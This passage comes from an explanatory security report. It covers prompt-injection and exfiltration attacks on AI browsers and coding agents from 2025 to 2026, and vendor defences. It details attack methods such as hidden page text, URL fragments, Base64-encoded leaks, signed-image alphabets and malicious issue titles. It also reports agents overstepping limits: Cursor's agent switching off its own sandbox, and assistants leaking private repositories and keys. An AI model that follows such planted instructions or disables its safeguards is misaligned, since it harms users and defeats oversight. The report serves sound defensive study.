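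In the second test, the researchers sent an email posing as a message from an investment manager at Wells Fargo. It came from a new ProtonMail address, which an attentive reader would have found suspicious, and linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank and opened the link itself, so the user never had to look at the sender's address or decide whether to click. It then asked the user to enter their login details and helped to fill in the form.

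Comet included Google Safe Browsing, which warns about sites already identified as dangerous, but it blocked neither the fake shop nor the phishing page. An injection classifier wouldn't have helped either, because the shop was simply offering a watch for sale.

Only the third test, which the firm calls PromptFix, was an indirect prompt injection. A message that seemed to come from a doctor's office led Comet to a page with a CAPTCHA. Because a CAPTCHA is meant to distinguish people from programs, Comet should have stopped and let the user solve it. Invisible text on the page said that this was a special CAPTCHA that Comet could solve itself, so Comet clicked the button and downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malware. The hidden instructions gave Comet a way to complete the user's request rather than overriding it.

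The researchers warned that scammers could refine their tricks against the same assistant their victims use until the tricks work. In a later test, Guardio got Comet to fall for a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting its tendency to explain its reasoning, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*. Radware had also learned from ChatGPT's displayed reasoning while developing ShadowLeak. Perplexity later made Comet ask permission before logging in or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

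### CometJacking

The security firm LayerX found that an attacker could take data from Comet with a link alone. The attack, a parameter-to-prompt injection called CometJacking, worked because Perplexity lets a web address contain a question for the assistant, and an attacker can write that question.

The link also contained a setting that controlled where Perplexity searched. When the researchers set it to an unrecognised value, the assistant searched its memory of the user instead of the web. That memory could include emails it had helped to write and appointments it had made. The assistant could also reach Gmail and Google Calendar through connectors.

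Perplexity had safeguards against such a theft. It kept personal information in memory separate from the contents of web pages, and it checked outgoing data for sensitive information. The attacker's link bypassed the separation by requesting data from memory directly. To get past the check, the link instructed the assistant to encode the data in Base64, as Radware had done with ChatGPT, and then run a short program that sent the result to the attacker's server. The check apparently looked for readable data and missed the encoded version.

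In the demonstrations, one link stole emails and another stole calendar invitations. LayerX wrote that an attacker could reach any sensitive data exposed in Comet, including login details, but it described no demonstration of that. The attack needed one click from a victim who had connected an email account or given the assistant other sensitive data.

LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025), published in October, included a different account from a Perplexity spokesperson. The spokesperson said that the report was badly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had later found the problem independently and patched it. The spokesperson also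 said that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Another firm's report to Perplexity had received the same "Not Applicable" verdict eight days earlier, so a confusing report may not fully explain the decision. Confusing reports can lead vendors to miss real flaws, and something similar may have happened with Slack in 2024.

### Instructions after the "#"

The earlier report came from Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, a network security company. He had found that an attacker could put instructions in the address of a legitimate website without changing the site. Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, named the attack after the "#" sign, which introduces the last part of an address, called the fragment. Here is an ordinary example:

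`https://example.com/handbook#leave`

The browser asks the server for the page called "handbook" and then scrolls to the section labelled "leave". It does not send that label, called the fragment, to the server. If the page has no section with that label, the browser usually still shows the page, so an attacker can put any text in the fragment without breaking the link.

Several AI browsers gave their assistants the full address of a page, including the fragment (the part after the "#"), as background for answering questions. A victim who opened a link to their bank with an attacker's instructions in the fragment would see the bank's real page. When they asked the assistant about it, the model also received the instructions and could follow them. The instructions did not appear in the bank's server logs or in a company's network monitoring, because the browser left the fragment out of its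 request for the page.

Simonovich tested six uses of the technique on Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome. Five put false information in the assistant's answer: a fake support number, invented financial news, dangerous installation advice, a wrong dose of a medicine and a fake login link. These worked to some degree on all three products. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often changed the link into a Google search. Neither measure corrected the false text, so a patient could still read the wrong dose on what looked like a trustworthy medical site.

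The sixth use was data theft, which worked only in Comet because Comet could act on its own. In the demonstration, a user on a bank's website asked whether they qualified for a loan. In the background, Comet sent the user's personal and account details to the attacker's server by including them in the web address it requested. The same prompts failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, though Simonovich doesn't explain why.

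The three affected companies responded very differently:

| | Google | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 23 August 2025 | 20 August | 30 July |
| First decision | Low severity, not a vulnerability | Opened a case the next day and confirmed the flaw on 12 September | Case closed as "Not Applicable" on 19 August |
| Later decision | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on 3 October | None | Rated critical on 10 October |
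| Fix | None at publication | Reported on 27 October | Completed on 18 November |

Google reproduced the behaviour within two days but directed Simonovich to a different reporting programme for Gemini problems, which also declined to fix the flaw. Google could reasonably call it less serious than the one in Comet, since Gemini didn't send any data to an attacker and the user still had to believe the false answer. Google had taken a similar view of invisible characters in emails. But Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw with much the same limits and looked for variants. Google had still not fixed the Gemini flaw when Simonovich published his findings on 25 November 2025.

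Perplexity had the most dangerous version and was the slowest to produce a final fix, which came 111 days after the first report. Simonovich couldn't reach the company at first, so he turned to Bugcrowd, which handles its flaw reports. Bugcrowd closed the case, then reopened it on 21 August after he sent more examples and was able to reproduce the attack. Nothing more happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted it had mishandled the report. This mishandling makes poor wording a less convincing explanation for Perplexity's rejection of CometJacking, but doesn't rule it out.

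A simple fix could be for the browser to leave the fragment out of the model's input, since most questions about a page don't depend on it. This wouldn't stop attacks that put instructions in the page itself.

HashJack worked only if the victim opened the attacker's link and then asked the assistant a question, whereas the Reddit comment in Brave's attack could affect anyone who came across the thread and asked for a summary. But HashJack let the attacker use any website, including ones that don't allow comments.

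### The address bar in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, the same day Brave published its screenshot attack. Security experts were warning about Atlas within two days (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Futurism describes an early demonstration in which a researcher asked Atlas to summarise a Google Docs file and got the words "Trust No AI" instead.

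On 24 October, Martí Jordà of the security firm NeuralTrust reported a problem with the address bar in Atlas, where users can type either a web address or a request to ChatGPT. SC Media explains that Atlas sends text that isn't a valid address to ChatGPT as a prompt, whereas most browsers send it to a search engine.

An attacker could therefore write text that looked like a web address but was not a valid one, and include instructions in it. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, suggests hiding such text behind a "Copy link" button. The victim pastes the text into the address bar, expecting to visit a website, and Atlas treats the instructions as a request from the user.

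Unlike instructions on a web page, this text arrives through the channel that the browser trusts most. A defence such as Microsoft's Spotlighting, which marks outside material, would probably leave it unmarked. Roman Samoilenko's 2023 attack on ChatGPT also depended on a victim pasting in text that a website had altered.

The demonstration made Atlas open NeuralTrust's own website, which is harmless. Jordà wrote that the same method might make it delete files from the user's Google Drive, but he didn't show this. He recommended that the browser make users choose between visiting an address and asking the assistant, and that it never switch between them by itself. This would add a click or keystroke for the user and would not require a model to judge the text.

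NeuralTrust published the flaw the same day it identified it, so OpenAI had no time to fix it first. Jordà's post includes no response from OpenAI. In a later account of its work on the browser's defences, OpenAI described prompt injection as an open challenge for agents such as the one in Atlas.

### A false memory planted from another site

Three days after NeuralTrust's report, LayerX published an attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. It relied on cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a method much older than AI assistants.

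The same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading a reply from another site, but it doesn't always stop the page from making the browser send a request there. If the user is logged in to the other site, the browser may attach their login cookie, and the site may carry out the request as if the user had made it. Websites usually defend against this by checking requests for a secret value that they include only in their own pages.

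In the attack on ChatGPT, a logged-in user clicked a link to a hostile page. The page sent a forged request that stored instructions in the user's ChatGPT memory. Nothing visible happened until the user's next question, which ChatGPT read along with the stored instructions. Because the memory belongs to the account, the instructions were also present when the user logged in from other browsers and computers.

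The demonstration targeted someone who was using ChatGPT to write software. The finished program included a line that would fetch more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT gave a mild, easily missed warning. LayerX described this as a way to "execute remote code", but in this example the attacker's code could run only after the user ran the program. Radware's ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, in development at about the same time, also used false memories, but it planted them with a file that the victim shared.

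The memory attack worked in any browser. LayerX argued that Atlas users faced more risk because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default and is poor at blocking phishing pages. It tested Atlas with 103 real malicious pages and compared the result with its earlier tests of other browsers:

| Browser | Malicious pages blocked |
|---|---|
| Edge | 53 percent |
| Chrome | 47 percent |
| Comet | 7 percent |
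| Atlas | 5.8 percent |

LayerX summarised this by calling Atlas users "up to 90% more vulnerable" than users of Chrome or Edge, but by its own figures, Atlas let through about 78 percent more malicious pages than Chrome and twice as many as Edge. These figures measure whether the browser blocked a page, not whether the assistant obeyed instructions on it or whether the user was fooled. LayerX sells browser security and chose the test pages itself, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the choice of pages alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

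LayerX reported the memory flaw to OpenAI and responsibly withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack. As a result, outsiders can't tell which check was missing from ChatGPT. LayerX's post doesn't include a reply from OpenAI or a date for a fix.

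## Coding copilots and poisoned repository metadata, May 2025 to October 2026

Programmers use AI assistants to explain code, fix bugs and review each other's changes. Much of this work happens on GitHub, where each project has a repository that holds its files and their history. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Both have a title and a description, and the description can include a comment that readers of the page don't see.

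This text is metadata, like the calendar titles, server logs and HashJack links in earlier attacks. A programmer who would never run a stranger's code may still let an assistant read a stranger's bug report. But the assistant usually holds an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, and some assistants can also run commands on a computer. If the assistant follows instructions in the report, the stranger can use whatever access the assistant has.

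In 2023, Rehberger used instructions on a web page to make ChatGPT expose a user's private repositories, but the user had to send ChatGPT to that page. From 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could put the instructions in the user's own project instead.

### A public issue exposes private repositories

GitHub offers a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to other services. It lets an assistant read issues and files and open pull requests in any repository that the user's token covers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by two of the security firm's researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones.

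1. The attacker opens an issue in the game's repository. It complains that the author deserves more recognition and asks for a section about them, based on the introductory files in all their repositories.
2. The developer asks Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app, to look at the game's open issues.
3. Claude reads the issue, then opens the private repositories and collects information from them.
4. Claude writes the new section and submits it as a pull request to the public repository, where anyone can read it.

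The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the developer's plan to move to South America and their salary.

Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this connector alone supplied the whole lethal trifecta. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins had needed two products from different companies, whereas here the developer had installed a single official one.

The model was Claude 4 Opus, then new, and the researchers call their instructions relatively simple. They also say that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack. They don't name the detectors or give a success rate, but the claim is plausible because the text looks like an ordinary request from an enthusiastic user.

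Claude Desktop asks for permission each time it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen "Always Allow". DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but that the researchers suspect many choose not to be asked. A careful developer could have noticed Claude opening private repositories for a task about a public one.

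Milanta and Beurer-Kellner don't blame the connector's code, because every tool worked as intended. They recommend giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs, and suggest limiting it to one repository per session. Ordinary software can enforce this limit, which would have stopped the attack as soon as Claude tried to leave the game's repository. The limit would also prevent Claude from copying a solution from one project to another when a developer asks it to. Invariant Labs was selling software that enforces such rules, but a developer can get much of the benefit by creating a token that covers a single repository.

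A list of approved tools would not have helped because, as Arora notes in *Exfil through an approved tool*, the user had approved every tool Claude used. Arora also found no CVE and no response from GitHub, although someone filed a report reproducing the attack in August 2025. Arora's page belongs to a small project, and the search may have missed something.

### CamoLeak spells out a secret in pictures

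In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security firm Legit Security found a way to extract private code through GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that he put his instructions in a pull request's description as a hidden comment, which is an official GitHub feature. The repository's owner is notified of the pull request as usual, but neither the notification nor the page displays the comment.

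Copilot Chat still received the comment. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the comment with that user's permissions, including access to private repositories. Mayraz first had Copilot put private code in a link, but the victim had to click it, so he needed an image to avoid the click.

GitHub had dealt with a simpler image-link leak in Copilot Chat in 2024. Its content security policy now let the browser load images only from servers GitHub owned. One of them, Camo, fetches outside images on the user's behalf. Many projects' introductory pages include pictures hosted elsewhere, and GitHub replaces each picture's address with a Camo address.

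The Camo address includes a signature, a code that GitHub computes from the original address with a secret key. When a browser asks for the picture, Camo fetches it only if the signature is valid. Copilot didn't have the key, so it couldn't write a valid Camo address containing a password it had read. The Teams server that EchoLeak used had no comparable check.

Mayraz got around this by collecting signed addresses in advance. GitHub signs an image address for anyone who includes it in a document, so he got a signed address for every letter and symbol he might need. He put the list in the hidden comment and told Copilot to display the secret as a row of these images.

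Suppose the secret is `ADA`. The attacker already has a signed address for A, which fetches `/a` from the attacker's server, and one for D, which fetches `/d`. Copilot writes three images, with addresses shortened here:

| Character | Image address in Copilot's answer | Request in the attacker's log |
|---|---|---|
| A | `camo.githubusercontent.com/3f81?517` | `/a` |
| D | `camo.githubusercontent.com/c07e?903` | `/d` |
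| A | `camo.githubusercontent.com/3f81?284` | `/a` |

The browser contacts Camo, which the CSP allows. Camo finds a valid signature each time and requests the picture from the attacker's server, which logs A, D, A. Every picture is one transparent pixel, so the victim sees nothing. Copilot adds the random number at the end of each address because the browser might otherwise reuse its stored copy of the first A, and the attacker would read only `AD`.

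Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT's image check and the later ZombieAgent attack spelled out secrets in the same way. The method works best for short secrets, since a 40-character key takes 40 images and a long file would take thousands. Mayraz used it to extract a description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that he also took keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

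GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images, and told Mayraz it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August. This is a good fix for the leak, and programmers can do without images in a chat about code. But Legit Security mentions no change to the way Copilot reads hidden comments. Mayraz had also used a hidden comment to make Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user, which blocking images wouldn't prevent.

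Legit Security gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 but documents only a demonstration of it. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a monitor that classifies news reports, labels the case as harm that had already happened. None of the accounts names anyone who lost code.

### An AI assistant sorts Cline's bug reports

In the Cline incident of February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of a widely used program, which was downloaded thousands of times. It is the most complete known case of an attack that appears to have begun with an issue title.

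Cline is an open-source AI programming assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort and answer new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. Claude ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job automatically when something happens in a repository. Any GitHub user could start this job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on the job's temporary machine.

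*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could reach Cline's users from there. Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the flaw within days of the change.

1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title looks like an error message and tells the reader to install a helper program before continuing.
2. Claude installs the program with npm, the standard tool for JavaScript packages. npm automatically runs a script in the package, so the attacker's code starts without Claude inspecting it.
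3. The script fills the repository's cache, a store of files that different jobs reuse, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the script puts altered versions in their place.
4. During the night, another job releases a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code and send out the tokens for publishing Cline.

Step 3 was necessary because the triage job had no permission to change or publish Cline, and the worst it could leak directly was a key for using Claude. But GitHub lets jobs on a repository's main branch share a cache, so a job with few permissions could affect one with many. GitHub had also made the attack easier in November 2025, when it began deleting files as soon as a cache exceeded its limit instead of once every 24 hours.

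The tokens for the test version would also have worked for the main version. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package, which was the same for both versions. An attacker with these tokens could have sent a hostile update to every developer with automatic updates on.

Khan tested the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, with his own key for Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He had used the cache technique in earlier research but doesn't report trying it on Cline, and he didn't steal Cline's tokens.

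He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then tried to reach the company three more times. Nobody gave him a substantive answer. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage assistant within 30 minutes.

### The wrong token

Cline's staff then tried to replace the credentials that an attacker might have taken. Rizwan (2026) writes in the company's *Post-mortem* that they correctly replaced the tokens for both extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong npm token. They checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

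On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was the same as the previous version except for an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

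Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The download count differs from the number of victims because automated systems also download packages, and one machine can download the same package several times. But some downloads did reach people's computers, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

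The harm was slight. Developers got OpenClaw, a program they hadn't asked for, which can run commands and read files. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that he considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Rizwan says nobody accessed or took users' data.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the official advisory rates the incident as low severity. That rating is fair for version 2.3.0 itself but is a poor measure of the danger, because the person who published that version could have included a program that stole passwords. Cline had no control that would have kept the added instruction harmless.

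### Did the attacker use Khan's route?

Khan published his findings eight days before the unauthorised release, but records show that the attack had already begun. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post.

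The issue's title closely followed one of Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that he had run the tests in a public copy of the repository. The attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's account. Khan had reported it to Cline almost four weeks earlier.

The evidence is strong for some steps of the attack and thin for others:

| Step | What Khan demonstrated | Evidence about the attacker |
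|---|---|---|
| Use an issue title to make Claude run code | It worked every time on his own copy | A similar title appeared in the real repository on 28 January |
| Alter the shared cache | Not reported for Cline | Night-time jobs failed in an unusual way from 31 January to 3 February |
| Steal publishing tokens | Not attempted | Someone had a working npm token by 17 February |
| Publish a release | Not attempted | Someone published version 2.3.0 |

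Khan recognised the failed jobs because his own cache-altering tool, Cacheract, leaves the same trace. The tool is public, so the attacker may have used it. The failed jobs and the issue title together make it likely that the tokens leaked by the route Khan had described. But neither Rizwan nor Bargury published a log of Claude running the attacker's command, and the attacker deleted the script that the command would have downloaded. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also describes the route as reported rather than established.

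It is less certain that the person who opened the issue also published the package. In his report, Bargury attributes both to the same unknown actor with high confidence. In his working notes, which he published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), he leaves the question open and allows that a third person may have obtained the stolen tokens. The evidence seems to fit the notes better.

The unknown actor who attacked on 17 February, eight days after Khan's disclosure, needed only a token that someone had stolen earlier. Cline had already removed the triage assistant, which prevented further prompt injection through it but couldn't undo the theft. Snyk's statement that the actor exploited "the same flaw" therefore can't be right about the prompt injection.

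Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter. A day earlier, it had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for researchers to attack. The package was harmless, which also fits this explanation. Even so, testing a flaw on thousands of people without their permission goes well beyond a demonstration.

As part of its repairs, Cline removed its AI triage, and Rizwan says that any future version will only be able to read. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Staff must now test each credential they revoke instead of relying on a list. Plate advises other projects to adopt the new system and also switch off the older kind of token, since a forgotten token still works.

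Khan had suggested a smaller change, letting the assistant read files and use a few GitHub commands but not run arbitrary commands. That would have kept most of its usefulness for sorting bug reports. Rizwan likewise writes that the original design was equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to the command line.

### Reviewers that publish their own keys

Other companies' assistants had a similar weakness. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published demonstration attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent under the name "Comment and Control".

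All three run in GitHub Actions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that such jobs start automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue. The victim doesn't have to ask for a summary or open a page, so the attacker also chooses when the attack happens.

Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws. Guan put instructions for it in a pull request's title. The assistant ran commands, found credentials on the machine and reported them as though they were a flaw in the code, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers used an issue title and a series of comments against Gemini CLI Action, which replied with its full API key.

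In each case, the assistant posted the secret on GitHub itself, in a comment or another place where its output normally appears, and the attacker read it there. As with the Reddit reply in Brave's attack on Comet, a filter had no suspicious server to block.

Outsiders usually propose changes to a project from a fork, their own copy of its repository. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default doesn't give the project's secrets to jobs started by pull requests from forks. An outsider could therefore use the pull-request version of the attack only against a project that had chosen a riskier configuration. Issues don't come from forks, and a job started by an issue can hold secrets, as in Cline's case.

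ThreatCluster, which reposted Guan's account, says Anthropic raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. Anthropic also told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It updated the documentation and stopped the assistant from using `ps`, which lists running programs.

Blocking `ps` is a narrow fix, because the command line offers other ways to find the same information. The documentation may matter more if it persuades projects to run the tool only on changes from people they trust. But a security reviewer is most useful for changes from strangers, which are the changes Anthropic's warning covers.

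### Browsers inside coding tools

Coding tools also now have built-in browsers that let both the developer and the assistant view a website. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reported on Forever Security's tests of five products. Gal Weizman, a researcher at the firm, found a way to escape the browser in all five.

A reader could easily take these for five more prompt injections, but only the Cursor attack depended on the assistant's judgement:

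| Product | What went wrong | Type of fault | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent ran a command hidden in a web page | Assistant's judgement | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address shown above it | Ordinary browser flaw | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local file could read other files on the computer | Ordinary browser flaw | Not among those listed as open |
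| VS Code (Microsoft) | Same as Claude Desktop | Ordinary browser flaw | No fix |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Same as Claude Desktop | Ordinary browser flaw | No fix |

In the attack on Cursor, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved by pressing Enter. Cursor normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can do. When the sandbox blocked this one, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had instructed it to.

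The command only opened Calculator, but an attacker could have run anything the developer had permission to run. The attack didn't succeed every time, and Help Net Security gives no success rate. It still shows that a sandbox is a deterministic defence only if the agent can't turn it off. Weizman says his firm has seen agents get around their own safeguards in other research.

The flaw in GitHub Copilot would have fooled a person even if the product had contained no AI model. The app accepted whatever address a page gave as its own, checking only that it looked like a web address. Weizman's page displayed a fake sign-in form under GitHub's real login address. The agent's list of open tabs showed the same false address, so asking the agent would not have revealed the fake. GitHub fixed the flaw before Forever Security filed a report.

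The remaining three products let a file in a project read the rest of the disk. A developer downloads a hostile project, asks the assistant to set it up, and clicks a link the assistant provides. The page that opens can then collect login keys and other secrets from elsewhere on the computer. The assistant is carrying out the developer's request when it provides the link, and the browser fails to protect the files, so the flaw would remain even if the model recognised every planted instruction.

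Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever Security's reports, pointing out that their tools ask whether the developer trusts a project's folder before working on it. Their argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a project will often run its code, which can usually read the disk anyway. Weizman answers that everyone grants trust because the tools are unusable without it. Anthropic was also inconsistent. It rejected the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day.

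OpenAI had not replied to Forever Security's report of 27 July. Weizman advises teams to review the projects they have marked as trusted and check the web pages inside them until Microsoft and OpenAI release fixes.

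## Browser makers' defences and the cases that tested them in 2026

After the 2025 attacks on Comet and Atlas, browser makers strengthened their defences. Some of the new measures use a model to judge whether text or a proposed action is hostile. Others are limits in ordinary software, which apply even if an attacker has fooled the model. In 2026, researchers published ways to bypass both types. All of their attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers reported no victims.

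### OpenAI trains an attacker against Atlas

OpenAI built a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The attacking model writes a possible injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
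3. The attacking model revises the injection in light of that record, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

Outside attackers have less information to work with, because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI says its attacking model found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed, and could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

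In one example, an email in the user's inbox contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the resignation letter instead. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had retrained the agent's model against newly found attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

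Retraining helps against attacks like the ones OpenAI has found, but it can't guarantee that a new one will fail. OpenAI accepts this and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It gave no success rates before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Logged-out mode sets a firmer limit because the agent browses without being signed in to the user's accounts. If a hostile page sends it to the user's mailbox, it finds only a login page. The agent can still compare prices in this mode, but it can't answer email. OpenAI recommends the mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts.

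Atlas's defences also depend on the user. Fortune describes Watch Mode as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites, but it helps only if they pay attention. OpenAI designed the agent to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, but doesn't say whether the agent asked before sending the resignation letter.

### Google limits the sites its agent can use

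Google put more of its protection outside the model that reads web pages. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a main model that reads pages and proposes actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action based on whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text that an attacker plants on the page can't reach it directly.

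Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's site contains instructions to open the user's email. If the main model proposes opening Gmail, the critic should reject the action because it has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. An action close to the user's request, such as sending a reply to the wrong person, would be harder to catch. The critic is also a model, so it can make mistakes.

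Google's other main measure restores part of the same-origin policy, which normally stops one website's programs from reading another's pages. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of sites the agent may read and a list of sites where it may also click and type. If the task is to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed only to read the recipe site, but also to click and type on the shop's site. Instructions hidden in the recipe couldn't make it post on a forum, because the forum is on neither list. Chrome can also withhold from the agent any parts of a page that come from unlisted sites, such as advertisements.

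The browser enforces the lists even if an attacker fools the main model. But another model, which isn't given web content, selects the relevant sites, and a wrong selection could still give the agent access to sites it doesn't need. The lists also can't help much when the same site holds the private data and offers a way to send it out. For example, an agent answering email needs to read the mailbox and write messages in it.

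Google first released a simpler version that kept only the list of sites the agent could both read and use. Parker explains that it is hard to get the balance right without seeing how the limits affect people's tasks.

Chrome has some fixed rules as well. The agent can open an address the model has written only if that address is already known and public, much as in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a list of sensitive sites. The model can't read passwords stored in Google Password Manager, and the user has to approve each sign-in. However, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, which is less certain than a fixed rule.

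### Anthropic's permissions and Perplexity's classifier

Anthropic's assistant is an extension for Chrome. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the extension can't open certain kinds of site, such as those known for pirated content, and asks before opening financial ones. Company administrators can restrict it to approved sites. If the user connects the password manager 1Password, it can fill in a login without passing the password to the model.

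Other protections depend on models. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated attacks and screens web content with classifiers. When a classifier detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. Another classifier checks each action against the user's request and blocks any that don't match.

In 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude act without the user's approval if the last of these classifiers rates the action safe. This is now the default for many subscribers, though they can switch back to approving actions themselves. The change may reduce security less than it seems, since most developers in Anthropic's earlier test failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. But it makes users' safety depend more on the classifier.

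Anthropic still advises against using the extension for bank accounts, medical information or sensitive work data. It suggests a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to such accounts. Like Atlas's logged-out mode, this would limit the damage if Claude followed a hostile instruction.

Perplexity released an open-source classifier called BrowseSafe, which screens web content for planted instructions. Lasso Security, which had previously compromised Comet, reported getting attacks past BrowseSafe by encoding them. Lasso tested BrowseSafe in its own environment, so the result doesn't establish how often such attacks would get past all of Comet's defences.

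Perplexity has also added limits that don't depend on recognising an attack. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Comet now blocks its agent from opening files on the user's computer and lets users list websites where the agent isn't allowed to act.

| Maker | Measures that rely on a model's judgement | Limits that don't require the model to recognise an attack |
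|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Retraining against attacks | Logged-out mode |
| Google | Critic, injection classifier, choice of relevant sites | Blocking unlisted sites, checking web addresses, asking before listed sensitive sites |
| Anthropic | Training, classifiers for content and actions | Site lists, keeping passwords from the model at login |
| Perplexity | BrowseSafe | Blocking local files and sites the user has listed |

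### What a 1 percent success rate means

Anthropic tried 123 attacks on its browser extension during the August 2025 pilot and reported that its safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. Willison called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic also reported that the rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types.

In November, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and wrote that even 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk". The latest figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in 2026, and from its safety page:

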